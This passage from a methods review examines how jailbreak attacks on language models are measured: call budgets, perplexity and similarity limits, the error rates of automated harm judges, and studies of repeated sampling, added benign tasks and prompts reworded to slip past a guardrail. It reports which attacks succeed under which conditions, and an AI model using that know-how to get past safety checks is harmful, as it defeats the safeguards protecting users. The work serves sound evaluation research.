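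Limits on other quantities can exclude whole kinds of attack. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) lets an attack add ten tokens after the original input. This makes two suffix attacks easy to compare, but the paper leaves out rewriting attacks because they change the original input. A perplexity limit can apply to every kind of prompt, which is its main advantage over a limit on added tokens.

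A limit on effort is equally general. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of times an attack may call the target model. Its measure, ASR@B, is the share of requests for which at least one of the first B calls produces a harmful answer. The paper compared 11 attacks and found that the choice of B could reverse their ranking. On Llama 3.1 8B with five calls, TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, scored 60.5%, while repeated random alteration scored 43.5%. With 100 calls, TAP scored 91.5% and random alteration scored 96.0%.

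He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success across a range of budgets. Plotting success against perplexity limits, from loose to strict, would similarly show whether the ranking of attacks depends on the limit. Their results also show that fixing one resource is not enough, since the attack with the highest average success needed fewer than four calls to the target on average but made many calls to the attacker's own model.

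*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success less credit the more steps it took, instead of setting a cut-off. GCG's scores fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points across three model families, while a single-step attack's scores did not change. A cut-off can count one of two nearly identical prompts as a success and the other as a failure, which a discount avoids. But someone must choose how steep the discount is, which brings back the problem of choosing weights for a combined score.

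A fuller comparison would limit both perplexity and the number of calls to the target model. Random alteration does well with 100 calls, but if the alterations introduce misspellings, many of its prompts may exceed a strict perplexity limit. Another attack could write fluent prompts but need too many calls. Testing each limit separately would not show which attacks can meet either limit alone but not both together.

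## Whether the prompt measures predict harmful answers

There is little evidence that similarity or perplexity predicts whether a prompt will get a harmful answer. Both scores describe the prompt rather than the response, where any harm lies, and the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. Testing for a link also requires a reliable count of harmful answers, and most published success rates make that look easier to get than it is.

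### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on which requests the attacker might make, what the attacker can do, what counts as success, and how researchers combine several attempts. Two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its own probability (measurement validity).

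A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, the suffix method. Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in this comparison, similar to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A trial that did this would fail the test of coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

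Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks tokens. It drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG had one response per request. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The two published success rates therefore do not show which attack is more effective.

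Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests and 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). But the chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance per response becomes a much larger chance of at least one success.

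They also sent the 160 plain requests from JailbreakRadar to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In JailbreakRadar's own tests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but repeating the plain request is a strong baseline.

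The prompt was the same on every attempt, so its similarity to the original request stayed at 1 and its perplexity was constant. JailbreakRadar had reported a success rate of 31% for a single attempt with the same requests. Neither similarity nor perplexity can explain any of the difference between 31% and 83%.

### The same conditions for similarity and perplexity

Comparisons of average similarity or perplexity can also be incoherent, because the average depends on which prompts are included. Suppose an attack produces ten prompts for a request. Nine have a similarity of 0.80 and fail, and one has a similarity of 0.50 and succeeds. The average similarity is 0.77 over all ten prompts but 0.50 over the successful ones. It would therefore be meaningless to compare one attack's average over all its prompts with another's average over only its successful prompts.

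An average over successful prompts alone also can't show whether a score predicts success, so researchers need scores for the failed prompts too. If successful prompts have a mean perplexity of 30, for example, low perplexity might help, or the failed prompts might have had the same mean.

These measures do less well on validity. Cosine similarity mostly follows a prompt's topic and perplexity varies with length and repetition, so neither is a fully valid measure of the prompt's intent or fluency. Even perfect measures of intent and fluency would not measure harm. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about success criteria with a deliberately silly example in which unsafe behaviour means any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Researchers could measure this precisely, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

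The original requests can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of JailbreakRadar's requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A jailbreak prompt made from one of the acceptable requests could be faithful, fluent and "successful" without producing any harm.

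### How far judges can be trusted

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* checks several automated judges against human labels for 2,000 responses, which came from four models and five attacks on 50 requests. Two of the paper's authors labelled the responses without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They marked harm and relevance separately and counted a response as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant.

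| Judge | Accuracy | Failed attempts counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2 13B) | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, authors' instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 8% | 52% |

Llama 3 70B missed 42% of successes with the instructions from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, but only 6% when the instructions listed the kinds of content to treat as harmful. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often needs to be told which categories count as harmful.

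An accuracy of 92% can still produce a misleading success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − α))

where α is the true success rate. For the HarmBench classifier, the two shares are 0.82 and 0.04. If α is 0.30, the measured rate is 0.27, which is close. If α is 0.05, the measured rate is 0.08, and almost half of the recorded successes are false.

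These error rates vary with the responses being judged. If the HarmBench classifier always caught 82% of successes, no attack could have a measured success rate above 0.82, but the same classifier gave PRS, the strongest attack in the perplexity-limit experiment, an average of 0.89 before the limit applied. It must therefore have caught a larger share of PRS's successes than of those in the labelled sample.

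An evaluator's error rates can also vary by subject. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its evaluator wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks truly succeeded half the time in both subjects, the measured success rates would be about 35% in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

#### Errors that depend on the prompt

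The most serious problem for the prompt measures arises when a judge's errors depend on the kind of prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes may confuse a model into giving made-up answers, which judges then count as successes. Suppose readable and unreadable prompts both truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge catches 82% of successes in each group. If it wrongly counts 4% of failures as successes for readable prompts and 15% for unreadable ones, the measured success rates are 12% and 22%. High perplexity would then seem to predict success only because the judge makes more mistakes on unreadable prompts.

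Maple and colleagues report that responses to altered prompts are harder to assess than responses to plain ones, for both trained people and automated judges, especially when the responses are in encoded or narrative form. They grade each model against a fixed reference, which should remove some of the error that all models share but would not remove errors that differ between kinds of prompt.

#### Errors that build up over many attempts

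False positives also accumulate. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out that an attack that never works will eventually seem to succeed if tried often enough. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses as harmful, the measured success rate after 50 independent attempts is 87%. Such errors may account for some of the 83% success rate for repeated plain requests.

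*Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested huge numbers of altered prompts on a small Qwen model, with 500 of the responses labelled by hand. Only 14% of the successes recorded by one judge, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, people found just 2 harmful responses among the 97 that Granite alone had flagged. However, the more precise HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one of the two judges had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

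### StrongREJECT and later checks of its scores

The StrongREJECT judge gives refusals a 0 and scores other responses from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they are. An answer that complies but offers nothing useful should therefore score low.

Souly and colleagues tested StrongREJECT on responses from four models to 60 requests, altered by 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated each response, and the researchers treated the median rating as correct. They compared automated judges by how well each predicted that median. One of the four models, Dolphin, often gives detailed harmful answers, so the test also showed whether a judge would recognise real harm. StrongREJECT's scores agreed closely with the human ratings.

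Later human checks are less favourable. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. They came from four models and five kinds of attack, including plain requests. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

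The same paper tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so agreement between them did not solve the problem.

These results do not contradict the 92% accuracy that Boreiko and colleagues found for the HarmBench classifier. Their sample presumably included many obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out the responses that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, so those that remained were the most likely to mislead a judge. Because of this selection, the 22% also does not measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

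Raising the threshold does not fully fix the problem. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* used a threshold of 0.8 and had one person check all 65 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged for one attack on a defended Llama 3 model. The check lowered the success rate from 0.367 (22 of 60 requests) to 0.117 (7 of 60).

#### Splitting success into parts

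Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*, replace the single verdict with three yes-or-no questions: whether the response breaks the provider's rules, whether it gives information relevant to the request, and whether it is truthful to the request's intent. If a model agreed to write malware but supplied a function that adds two numbers, a judge that checks only for compliance would count the response as a success. Three annotators answered the questions for 250 pairs of requests and responses, and the F1 score of their method was 17% higher on average than those of three existing methods.

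Prompt similarity more plausibly predicts whether a response is relevant to the original request than whether it breaks the rules. A prompt that no longer asks for something is less likely to obtain it. But Cai and colleagues judge whether a response breaks the rules without looking at the prompt, so a response can break them even if it has nothing to do with the original request. A study that records only whether the rules were broken could therefore miss the effect that similarity is most likely to have.

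### Evidence linking prompts to responses

A direct test would take many prompts made from the same request, score each for similarity and perplexity, collect several responses to each, and have people label the responses. The prompts should share a request because models answer some requests much more readily than others. Three studies from 2026 each cover part of this test.

#### Adding benign tasks

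In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) combined each of 100 harmful requests with one to five benign tasks in a single readable prompt. A language model rated how fully each response carried out the harmful request, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table gives averages over 100 responses for plain requests and 2,000 for each number of added tasks.

| Model | Plain request | One benign task | Three benign tasks | Five benign tasks |
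|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

For the first four models, responses carried out the request less fully as the number of benign tasks grew. The other two models showed no clear trend after the first added task. For Qwen3-4B, the share of requests with at least one success rose from 3% to 96% over the same range, but the number of attempts per request also rose from 1 to 101.

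Tian and Tandon point out that the averages include failed attempts, so the decline does not show that successful answers became less complete. An average of 0.08 could mean that 8% of responses fully carried out the request, or that 32% scored 0.25, with the rest scoring 0 in either case.

Most of Qwen3-4B's average score for plain requests came from responses that the HarmBench classifier labelled as failures. The classifier counted only 3 of the 100 responses as successes. Even with perfect ratings, those three could contribute no more than 0.03 to the average of 0.105, so the failed responses contributed at least 0.075. That is several times the later decline from 0.092 to 0.076, so a small change in how the rating model scores failed responses could produce the whole trend for this model.

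Adding benign tasks on unrelated subjects should also lower a prompt's cosine similarity to the request, so similarity and fulfilment would probably fall together. But fulfilment could fall either because the combined prompt expresses the request less clearly, or because the model responds less fully to a clear request when it has other tasks to do. A measure of the prompt could detect only the loss of clarity, and the experiment rated only the responses.

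#### Perplexity of the prompt and the response

The best evidence on perplexity comes from plots in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which compare the perplexity of prompts and responses with StrongREJECT's scores. Responses with high perplexity almost always had low scores. High prompt perplexity was a weaker sign of failure except at values above 100, and some prompts with high perplexity still succeeded when the response was fluent. The paper does not report correlations, so it is unclear how much better response perplexity predicted the scores than prompt perplexity did.

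Part of this relationship comes from the judge's criteria, since an incoherent response is unlikely to be specific or convincing. With a different judge, the result could reverse. The same paper reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to toxic gibberish from a model with a defence called Circuit Breakers, which makes the model respond to harmful requests with incoherent text. Response perplexity is available only after the model has answered, so it cannot help to screen prompts, but it could still help researchers find suspicious successes to check by hand.

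Experiments that limit perplexity, forcing prompts to be more predictable, provide more direct evidence about prompts. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, Boreiko and colleagues found that PRS's success rate fell from 0.90 without a limit to 0.62 under their main limit and to at most about 0.25 under their stricter one. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the main limit only lowered PRS's success rate from 0.97 to 0.96. Researchers can therefore infer little about a prompt's chance of success from its perplexity unless they also know the attack and the target.

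#### Rewording prompts to look less familiar

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that compares each incoming prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, then checks the prompts that pass against descriptions of known attack strategies. For the test, they reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to the known ones.

| Outcome with the defence in place | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
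|---|---|---|
| Passed both input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Produced a successful jailbreak | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The rewording let 232 prompts pass the comparison with known jailbreaks, but only 48 of them also passed the check against attack strategies. Of those 48, 20 succeeded (about 42%), compared with 71% for the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving away from known jailbreaks may weaken the features that make a prompt effective. Repeated rewording could also have damaged the request itself, as synonym swaps did in Morris and colleagues' study.

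This experiment measures similarity to known attacks, which can vary independently of similarity to the original request. For example, a familiar role-play template stays close to known jailbreaks whatever request it contains, and a plain request matches the original exactly but may look nothing like a known jailbreak. The lower success rate is therefore not direct evidence that prompts closer to the original request work better.
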